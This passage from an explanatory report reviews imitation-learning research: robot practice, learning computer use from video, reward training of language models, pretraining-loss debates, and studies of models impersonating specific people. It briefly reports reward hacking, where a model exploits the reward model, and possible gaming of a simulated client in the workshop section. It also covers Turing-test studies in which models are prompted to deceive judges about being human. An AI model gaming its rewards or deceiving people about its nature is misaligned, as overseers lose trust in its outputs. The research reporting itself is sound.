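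Practice could also remove a specific fault. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the imitation-trained model often folded it wrongly. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

DAgger's theory suggests that an expert's corrections should be enough. Amin and colleagues found them useful for large mistakes, but doubt they can fix everything. Taking over a moving robot disrupts the work, operators don't correct consistently, and corrections provide little information about how to do the whole job faster. A person answering questions about an email has more time to think, so corrections may work better in an office.

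### Hundreds of thousands of hours

Practice is not the only way robots have improved. Generalist, another robotics company, collects most of its experience from people wearing low-cost recording devices while they work. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes models trained on 270,000 hours of this kind of data from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. After further supervised training on particular tasks, their error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

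$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data in the initial training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each task. Every doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. This held only for large enough models. Models with six or seven billion parameters kept improving as data was added, but those with a billion soon stopped improving.

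Real robots also succeeded more often when their models had more initial training, given 5.6 hours of demonstrations for the tasks at hand. This result matters more than the one on prediction error, which can be a poor guide to success. The best results, up to 99% on certain tasks, came from combining all the initial data with more than 550 hours of task demonstrations.

Generalist's extra hours added new places and activities, whereas Park and Levine's larger datasets contained more examples of the same task. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Park and Levine's finding that extra demonstrations can hurt. Generalist also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

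Generalist's next model learned from more than half a million hours of data. *GEN-1* (2026) compares the two generations with a version that had no initial training.

| Task | No initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0, and can work faster than its demonstrators. The improvement from 19% to 64% is stronger evidence for imitation than the later rise to 99%, because it came from learning how people do other things. The later rise came with more data, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, and Generalist doesn't say how much each contributed. Generalist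 also says that some tasks it has tried don't reach 99%.

One hour is very little, but it teaches only one task. Physical Intelligence tried for a wider range with *π0.7* (2026). The company reports that this single model matches versions specialised for particular tasks and can combine skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. But π0.7 isn't a test of imitating people alone, because its training data include attempts by models that had already been trained with rewards.

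Commercial users still need to adapt these models and monitor them. One Physical Intelligence customer uses an earlier model, adapted to its work by supervised fine-tuning, and reports that it succeeds more often and works faster than the version before it. The customer also keeps a remote team to step in when a robot needs help. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

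### Turning screen recordings into demonstrations

The internet holds millions of hours of people using computers, in coding livestreams, film-editing tutorials and recordings of games. These videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the person pressed or how the mouse moved, so behaviour cloning can't use them directly.

The missing actions are often easy to work out. If a K appears in a document, the person probably pressed the K key. An *inverse dynamics model* learns to make such inferences from a smaller set of recordings that include the actions. It then labels the remaining videos with the inferred actions, and a second model learns from them by ordinary behaviour cloning.

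Researchers first tried using inverse dynamics models to label videos with actions in simple simulated environments. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) was the first project to do this at scale, according to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of Minecraft play by contractors and used it to label other people's videos. The resulting agent played competently, but it could use only the last six seconds of play. That is too short for most office jobs, where a worker may need a figure that was on the screen an hour ago.

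Standard Intelligence, a six-person company, applied the method to general computer use in 2026. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label a collection of 11 million hours. It then trained FDM-1, the model that operates the computer, on part of this collection. At 2,000 working hours a year, the whole collection amounts to 5,500 years of work. H would produce about 80,000 hours in a forty-year career, or 0.7% of the collection.

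The labelling model can use later frames of the video to infer an action, which FDM-1 cannot do when it acts. Copying a sentence, for example, may not show on screen until the person pastes it. The labelling model first fills in the actions it predicts with the most confidence, then uses them to infer the less certain ones.

FDM-1 predicts the next key press or mouse movement from the earlier video and actions. Its video encoder fits about an hour and 40 minutes of screen recording into a million tokens. Because FDM-1 did not start from a language model and writes out no reasoning before it acts, it is an unusually direct test of how much a model can learn about using a computer by copying what people do.

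In demonstrations, FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D design program Blender and found a fault in a mock banking app by trying many unusual sequences of actions. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a real car around a block in San Francisco using the arrow keys. These examples are unusually varied, but they don't show how often the model succeeds, and the announcement gives no success rates for office tasks.

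Standard Intelligence also compared models trained on inferred actions with models trained on contractors' recorded actions. The models trained on inferred actions did better on tests of hitting targets with the mouse and operating on-screen controls. They learned more slowly on typing and verbal tests, which cover the skills an assistant needs most. The company attributes this to labelling errors. An employer could avoid such errors by recording H's keystrokes directly, but could not collect millions of hours of recordings that way.

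Physical work is harder to label because hand movements don't correspond to a fixed set of keys. *DreamDojo* uses 44,000 hours of first-person video and replaces the missing action labels with codes that the model learns. It trains a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action, so something else still has to choose the actions.

In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, Standard Intelligence says it expects this approach to produce superhuman performance on general computer tasks. It also says AI will have to explore and build skills in new environments, far beyond its training data, and calls this a substantial change from how companies train models now. This partly agrees with Byrnes's argument. Video may teach a model many existing skills without teaching it to acquire new ones the way a person does.

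### From the workshop to the inbox

Some of the robot findings probably don't carry over to office work. Language models choose one token at a time and use a long history successfully, so imitation doesn't always fail when control is step by step, as it almost completely did with robots. H's hidden plan is more likely to be a problem. If H has asked three hotels for prices and intends to book the cheapest, an email from one of them doesn't show that intention. A model that sees only this email might accept the first offer. Even if it also sees the earlier emails, it still has to work out why H sent them.

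The robots' jobs were also short and repetitive. Amin and colleagues allowed 200 to 600 seconds per attempt. Their robot made espresso for 13 hours, but a spilled cup did not change the next order. By contrast, a wrong date in a conference invitation can affect hotel bookings, flights and the programme for weeks.

Practice is harder to arrange as well. A robot can fold hundreds of shirts badly without much harm, but H can't send a client hundreds of versions of the same email to see which works best. A simulated client would allow more attempts, though the model might learn to write what works on the simulation rather than on a real client. It is also easier to judge whether a shirt is folded with its collar facing up than whether a reply will keep a difficult client happy.

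Almost none of these experiments measured how closely the system imitated a person. Folding a box faster than any demonstrator could counts as an improvement, even though the robot no longer moves like the demonstrators. Generalist reports that GEN-1 improvises in ways well outside its training data, such as using its other hand to get a better grip on a washer. The company welcomes this but warns that it can also be a liability, because a robot must avoid actions its user doesn't want. The concern is greater for iterated amplification, because A[0] is supposed to do only what H would do.

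The most encouraging result for Cotra's assumption is that a model needs little task-specific data after broad initial training. If an office model needed one hour of H's records for each of 200 tasks, five working weeks of records would be enough. But H's rare tasks, such as rebuilding a trip after a cancelled flight, might not come up in those five weeks.

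## Experiments with language models: what demonstrations teach and what rewards add

Language-model assistants learn in roughly the same order as the shirt-folding robots, first from records of what people did and then from the results of their own attempts. Developers can save a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can ask every copy the same questions and see what each stage added.

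### Demonstrations, then rewards

The best-known early comparison comes from OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which they trained from the base model GPT-3 in three steps.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them by supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts.
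2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The model wrote its own answers, and reinforcement learning raised the scores they got from the reward model.

With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, the main part of step 3 maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

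Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the imitator from step 1 and $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training. The logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is the KL divergence from the new model to the imitator, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Because of the penalty, the imitator still limits what the model does during reward training. Without it, the model tends to find answers that score highly on the reward model but that people don't like.

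Raters liked the original GPT-3's answers least. Putting a few good examples in the prompt helped, training on demonstrations helped more, and adding rewards brought a further gain. Raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations and then with rewards, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Rewards help partly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. For example, a contractor who couldn't write a good poem can still pick the best of four.

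Rewards did some harm too. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the final model made things up more often than the imitator, though less often than GPT-3. Accuracy at predicting recorded behavior was a poor guide to performance, as it was for Park and Levine's robots. After the first pass through the data, further training made the imitator worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, but people liked its answers better.

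### A copy that sounds right

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* that ratings can mislead. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens, mainly from conversations that users had posted online. Their demonstrator was a model rather than a person, which should make imitation easier because ChatGPT will answer as many questions as anyone sends it.

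About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on questions with known answers, the copies scored barely better than their base models. Training on 100,000 varied ChatGPT outputs did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on some tests accuracy fell as the amount of training data grew.

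One pair of answers shows how the raters could be so impressed. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, both models opened with an overview, listed the differences and finished with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was wrong throughout. Gudibande and colleagues think that raters without expertise or much time missed errors like these. They had left programming questions out of the rating exercise because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

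Copying did work for a narrow task. Training on just 6,000 examples, all of them ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in Natural Questions, raised accuracy sharply. Starting from a larger base model also improved results on every kind of test.

Cotra's A[0] needs the broad kind of copying. H might type 100 million tokens in forty years, which is less than the largest dataset in this study. If that dataset couldn't bring a weak base model up to the demonstrator's level, H's records probably couldn't either. They might teach the model H's manner and routine tasks, but the base model must already have the general ability. Base models are now far better than those of 2023, which makes the proposal more plausible than the study suggests.

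### When the rules change

Demonstrations can also teach a habit too narrowly. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks, then tested it under altered rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions, and the test used left and right.

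The researchers first gave the model some supervised training on each task. They then continued with either more demonstrations or rewards for correct results.

| Test with changed rules | Before | After more demonstrations | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, correct solutions | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Reward training depended on imitation, even in the experiments where imitation's score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial demonstrations, reward training failed because the base model didn't answer in a usable form.

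Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) challenged the result in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They found that the demonstrations always came with the same instructions, so the model could ignore them without doing worse in training. When they varied the wording and meaning of the instructions during training, in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the imitator coped with new rules. Adding written-out reasoning to the demonstrations helped it with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat training with rewards. Unvarying instructions therefore seem the better explanation of most of the collapse. This is also a problem for anyone relying on H's records, because H has worked under one set of office rules and nobody can go back and vary them.

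### One success in twenty attempts

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. The model writes, say, eight solutions to a problem, and each correct one gets 1 point. Training makes solutions that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the solutions provide no training signal.

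Imitation determines where reward training can begin. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will produce at least one correct solution in about 34% of groups of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the first correct solution will take about 125,000 groups on average.

That raises a suspicion that rewards add no new abilities and only make existing ones reliable. The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called *pass@k*, where $k$ is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

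$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$, the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, is 5%, the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. Judged on a single attempt, the model usually appears unable to solve the problem, even though it can.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of nine problems and no chance of solving a tenth. After reward training, it always solves six of the ten and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4.5% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 60%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves 87% on average, while the trained model still solves 60%. The base model moves ahead at the 22nd attempt.

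Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their reward-trained models did better than the base models at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when allowed many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the reward-trained models could. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve, so in these experiments imitation added new abilities, while rewards made existing ones more reliable. However, the stronger model had itself learned from rewards.

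A correct final answer can also be a lucky guess. Answers in one popular competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, so luck alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Results from longer training weaken their conclusion. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with rewards for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the base model never solved, even with many attempts. This is possible because rewarded success on easier problems changes the model, which may then occasionally solve harder ones. Rewards can probably do more than make existing abilities reliable, but this takes long training and enough problems of the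 right difficulty.

Pass@k is still not a good standard for an assistant. If the assistant writes 64 drafts of a delicate email and each has a 5% chance of being good, about three will be good. Someone then has to find those three, whereas H would have sent a good email the first time.

### Getting more out of a base model

Karan and Du (2025) found a way to make base models more reliable without rewards, further training or any check of the answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, they raise the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and then rescale, which favours answers the model already considered likely:

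$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

This differs from favouring the most likely word at each step. Suppose a model can start a proof by factoring or by expanding. Factoring leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, while expanding leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. If we square the probabilities one step at a time, factoring gets a weight of $0.4^2$ and expanding gets $0.6^2$, so the model starts by expanding 69% of the time. If we square the probabilities of complete answers instead, factoring still gets $0.4^2$ but expanding gets only $3 \times 0.2^2$, so the model starts by factoring 57% of the time. The second method favours factoring because all of its probability is on one answer.

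No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. The table shows results for Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rewards in the last column were for mathematics only.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's sampling | After training with rewards |
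|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

The method needs several times as much computation per answer, but it recovers most of what rewards added in mathematics and does better in programming.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Random rewards raised this model's mathematics score by 21 points, compared with 29 for rewards based on correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from skills the model already had. They helped models from other families much less.

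Qwen's developers had added mathematical text written by an earlier, reward-trained Qwen model to the pretraining data. The "base model" in these experiments therefore partly imitates another AI system, and its hidden abilities may not all come from people. Running Karan and Du's method on a model like talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, would be a cleaner test of what hidden abilities a model can gain by imitating only people.

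### Playing better than the players

Favouring likely answers can even make an imitator better than everyone it copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* by training transformers on online chess games between players rated below a chosen limit. Models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 should take roughly 95% of the points against one rated 1,000.

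An example with three players illustrates the mechanism. In a certain position, each finds the best move only 40% of the time, and each tends to make a particular mistake.

| | Best move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Chloe | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model trained on all three | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model that can't tell which player a game came from learns the average in the last row. If it picks moves at those rates, it plays the best move 40% of the time, no better than the players it learned from. But the best move is the most common one in the average, so a model that always picks its most probable move will play the best move every time, even though each player usually misses it.

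Most systems can also move gradually between these extremes using a setting called *temperature*, $\tau$, which raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the table plays the best move 57% of the time, and at 0.25, 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature close to zero and found that most of the benefit came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a great deal.

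Averaging fails when the players share a mistake. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all favour mistake A, and on average play it 60% of the time and the best move 40%, a model that always picks the most likely move will play A every time, which makes it worse than any of them. The model also can't find a move that none of them would consider. In the chess experiments, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play clearly better than they did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in those players' choices. Telling the model whose game it is also removes the benefit of averaging, because it then predicts Ana's mistake for Ana, as people want from chess models fitted to individual players.

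A base model has learned from millions of writers, whose differing mistakes can average out, but H's records come from one person. A copy trained on them can still avoid H's occasional mistakes, such as a mistyped date, because the correct date remains the most common choice. Sriraman and colleagues' small models avoided such mistakes when they learned addition from an unreliable expert. But the copy will reproduce mistakes H makes every time, such as forgetting that a client's office closes on Fridays.

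Always choosing H's most common action also makes the copy less faithful. H moves the call only 70% of the time, but the improved copy always moves it. Its total variation distance from H is 0.3, compared with 0 for a copy that kept H's rates. The improved copy may well do better on average, but H probably had a reason for asking the client in some cases.

### How well models now predict text

These experiments all suggest that an assistant's potential depends heavily on the base model, so it is important to know how good the imitation in pretraining has become. OpenAI released figures on this in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods are ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He wants AI companies to track how well their base models predict unseen text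 and to use the result in shared safety standards.

The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. It is the behaviour cloning objective with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it measures prediction, not success at tasks.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

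Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The cause is uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the recent rate may not last.

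Part of any improvement may come from better text rather than better learning. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. They measured ability with simple benchmark questions rather than loss, because loss depends on how closely a model's training data resemble the test text.

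### What the loss leaves out

From 2023 to late 2025, assistants improved far more than their underlying imitation of human text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after the imitation stage and from the shift to models that reason before answering, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

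Anthropic replied with its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss wouldn't account for whatever rewards add. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the comparisons, which use Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
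|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 imitate text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

Rewards may not account for all of the improvement. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning within months of two other changes: models began writing out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computation per answer. One of Epoch AI's measures, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration at that time.

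The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss suddenly fell faster but general capability indices continued on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a base model might get much better at predicting the next token without the finished assistant improving as much.

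Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a broader comparison. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% of the overall rate (plausible range 35% to 75%). Rewards can't account for all of that progress, because developers also fine-tune open models on stronger models' answers.

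### What a lower loss means for copying people

OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase. Training can't change the part of the loss that comes from the programmers' unpredictability, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model's divergence from the programmers shrank by 0.15 per token. (Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's newer models splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4.) Nobody knows how much divergence remains, because nobody knows how predictable the programmers are.

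Even a small remaining divergence of 0.05 per token would add up to 15 over a 300-token email. Given an email the person wrote, a judge who knew exactly how the person and the model write would typically put the odds that the person wrote it at about three million to one. Real judges know much less, so a copy with a large divergence can still pass for a human.

Code is an odd sample of human behaviour because it follows strict rules, is finished work, and may have been partly written by AI systems, in which case the model is partly imitating other models. Ivanov found that measuring the loss on web pages or mixed text instead hardly changed the main estimate, which suggests that the choice of text matters less than it might. But those tests also average over many authors, so a model can improve on them without getting better at predicting H.

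The loss also doesn't measure how errors accumulate, because the model predicts each token from the preceding human-written text rather than from its own output. A capable assistant can also score badly. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable while having infinite perplexity.

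## Tests against particular people

Researchers have tested how well a model can copy a particular person by comparing model and person on conversations, survey answers, chess moves and phone use. In some studies, they trained the model on the person's behaviour, which is imitation learning. In others, they only described the person in the prompt of an already trained assistant, so any success may be partly due to the assistant's earlier training with rewards.

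### Passing for a stranger

The *Turing test*, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. The judge exchanges written messages with both, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test 1,023 times with students and paid online participants. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide.

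In some games, the models received a short prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave some background about the game. In others, they also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 36% of games with the short prompt and 73% with the persona. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rose from 38% to 56%. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23%. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% and Llama again won 56%.

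None of these models had trained on a particular person's behaviour for the test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Their developers had also trained them to behave like assistants, and the persona may have partly reversed the effect of that training.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games. A perfect copy of a human would be picked in half, so GPT-4.5's behaviour differed from people's. Jones and Bergen suggest that it fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the real humans did. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

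Other studies have also found that people struggle to recognise AI in text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, but 17 of the judges' 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people who had worked with teammates over text labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers.

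H's assistant faces a harder test because H's colleagues know H. In Jones and Bergen's games, students were harder to fool than online participants, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus.

### Passing for a friend

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) changed the game so that the judge had to recognise a friend. The judge chatted with the friend and an impostor for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. When all the players were human, judges picked the friend in only 17 of 30 rounds.

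The researchers then built an AI impostor for their lead author. They gave a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a prompt containing his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography, but didn't train it on his behaviour. Before each reply, the system also retrieved 50 relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages that he had sent or received over more than ten years.

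In 7 of 10 rounds, the lead author's friends chose the AI over another friend who was imitating him. They chose it over the lead author himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but a sample this small can reveal only large differences, and the judges were barely better than chance even when every player was human. The results therefore don't show that the AI is a perfect copy. The lead author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made his replies less typical of him.

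Several judges thought the AI overdid the man's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. One called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't push back. Another recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI had seen the same exchange but had not used it. Wellyanto and colleagues suspect that their prompt, which told the model to stay on topic, made it less likely to disagree.

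Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, trained a small model on a person's behaviour, using about ten years of a volunteer's private messages (1.16 million tokens). They fine-tuned one version on the messages, gave another access to relevant old messages, and combined the two methods in a third. The volunteer and the models then answered 60 questions, and judges ranked the answers by how likely the volunteer was to have written them.

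Seven friends ranked the volunteer's own answers first more often than any model's. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the models that could look up old messages but had not been fine-tuned. The friends thought models of that kind were the worst copies and preferred the combined versions, in which fine-tuning supplied the volunteer's style and the old messages supplied opinions. Adding older messages increased word overlap with the volunteer's answers up to about eight years back, then slightly reduced it. H's records from a decade ago may likewise no longer describe H accurately.

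Training also worked better than prompting in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). Judges who knew the person mistook a fine-tuned model with a memory system for that person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best model given only a prompt. Both studies used small models, so they don't show how close the best current models could get.

### People don't agree with themselves

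Judges can be fooled, so many researchers measure fidelity by asking a person and a model the same questions and counting how often their answers match. Even an ideal model wouldn't match every time, because people change their answers. Someone who supports a policy "strongly" may support it only "somewhat" two weeks later, without having thought about it in between.

Researchers therefore ask people the same questions twice and divide the model's score by the person's own consistency:

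$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the model matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

If H repeats 80% of the answers and the model matches 68%, the normalised score is $0.68/0.80 = 85\%$.

However, a model can sometimes score higher than H's own consistency. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no. If H has a fixed answer to 60% of them and answers the rest effectively at random, H repeats $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ of the answers, and no model can expect to match more than that. If H instead gives a usual answer to every question about 89% of the time, H still repeats about 80% of the answers, because $0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.80$. But a model that always gives H's usual answer matches 89% of them, for a normalised score of 111%. A copy that varies its answers as H does is more faithful but would score only 100%.

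### What an interview adds

The best-known use of this score is a Stanford-led study first released in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,052 adults each gave a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer, filled in surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games. The study's simulations scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. The researchers have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

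In the main simulations, the researchers gave the model information about a person and asked it to answer as that person would. They removed the question being tested from any survey data they gave it. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers, then gave it the person's interview and survey. The baseline was giving everyone the most common answer, and the target was matching people as well as they matched themselves. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the two each method closed.

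| Method | Answers matched | Normalised score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Told demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Told the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Told the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on other people, then told both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

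A normalised score of 92% is less impressive given that a method with no information about the person gets 75%, but the interviews clearly helped. They contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model grounds to infer the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Even with only a random fifth of the interview, the model matched 67.1% of the answers.

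The interview and survey did not help predict participants' choices in the games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on them were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' choices differed by 0.21 between the first and second times they played. The model tended to choose what would earn the most money, which people often don't do. This suggests that a copy of H may be inaccurate, since H's job consists more of making choices than of giving opinions.

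### Right on average and wrong about the person

A model can also get the average right without any information about the individuals. Suppose H and three colleagues rate how much they dislike early meetings, from 1 to 7, and answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's width, which is 6. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the model predicts higher ratings for the people who gave higher ratings.

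| Model's answers | Average (true value 4) | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.92 | none |
| 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.83 | −1 |
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first model gets the average exactly right and has the highest accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish between the four people. The second gets both the average and the spread right, but it confuses the person who dislikes early meetings most with the one who minds them least. Only the third ranks everyone correctly, and it has the lowest accuracy. When most people give similar answers, a model can score well by ignoring their differences.

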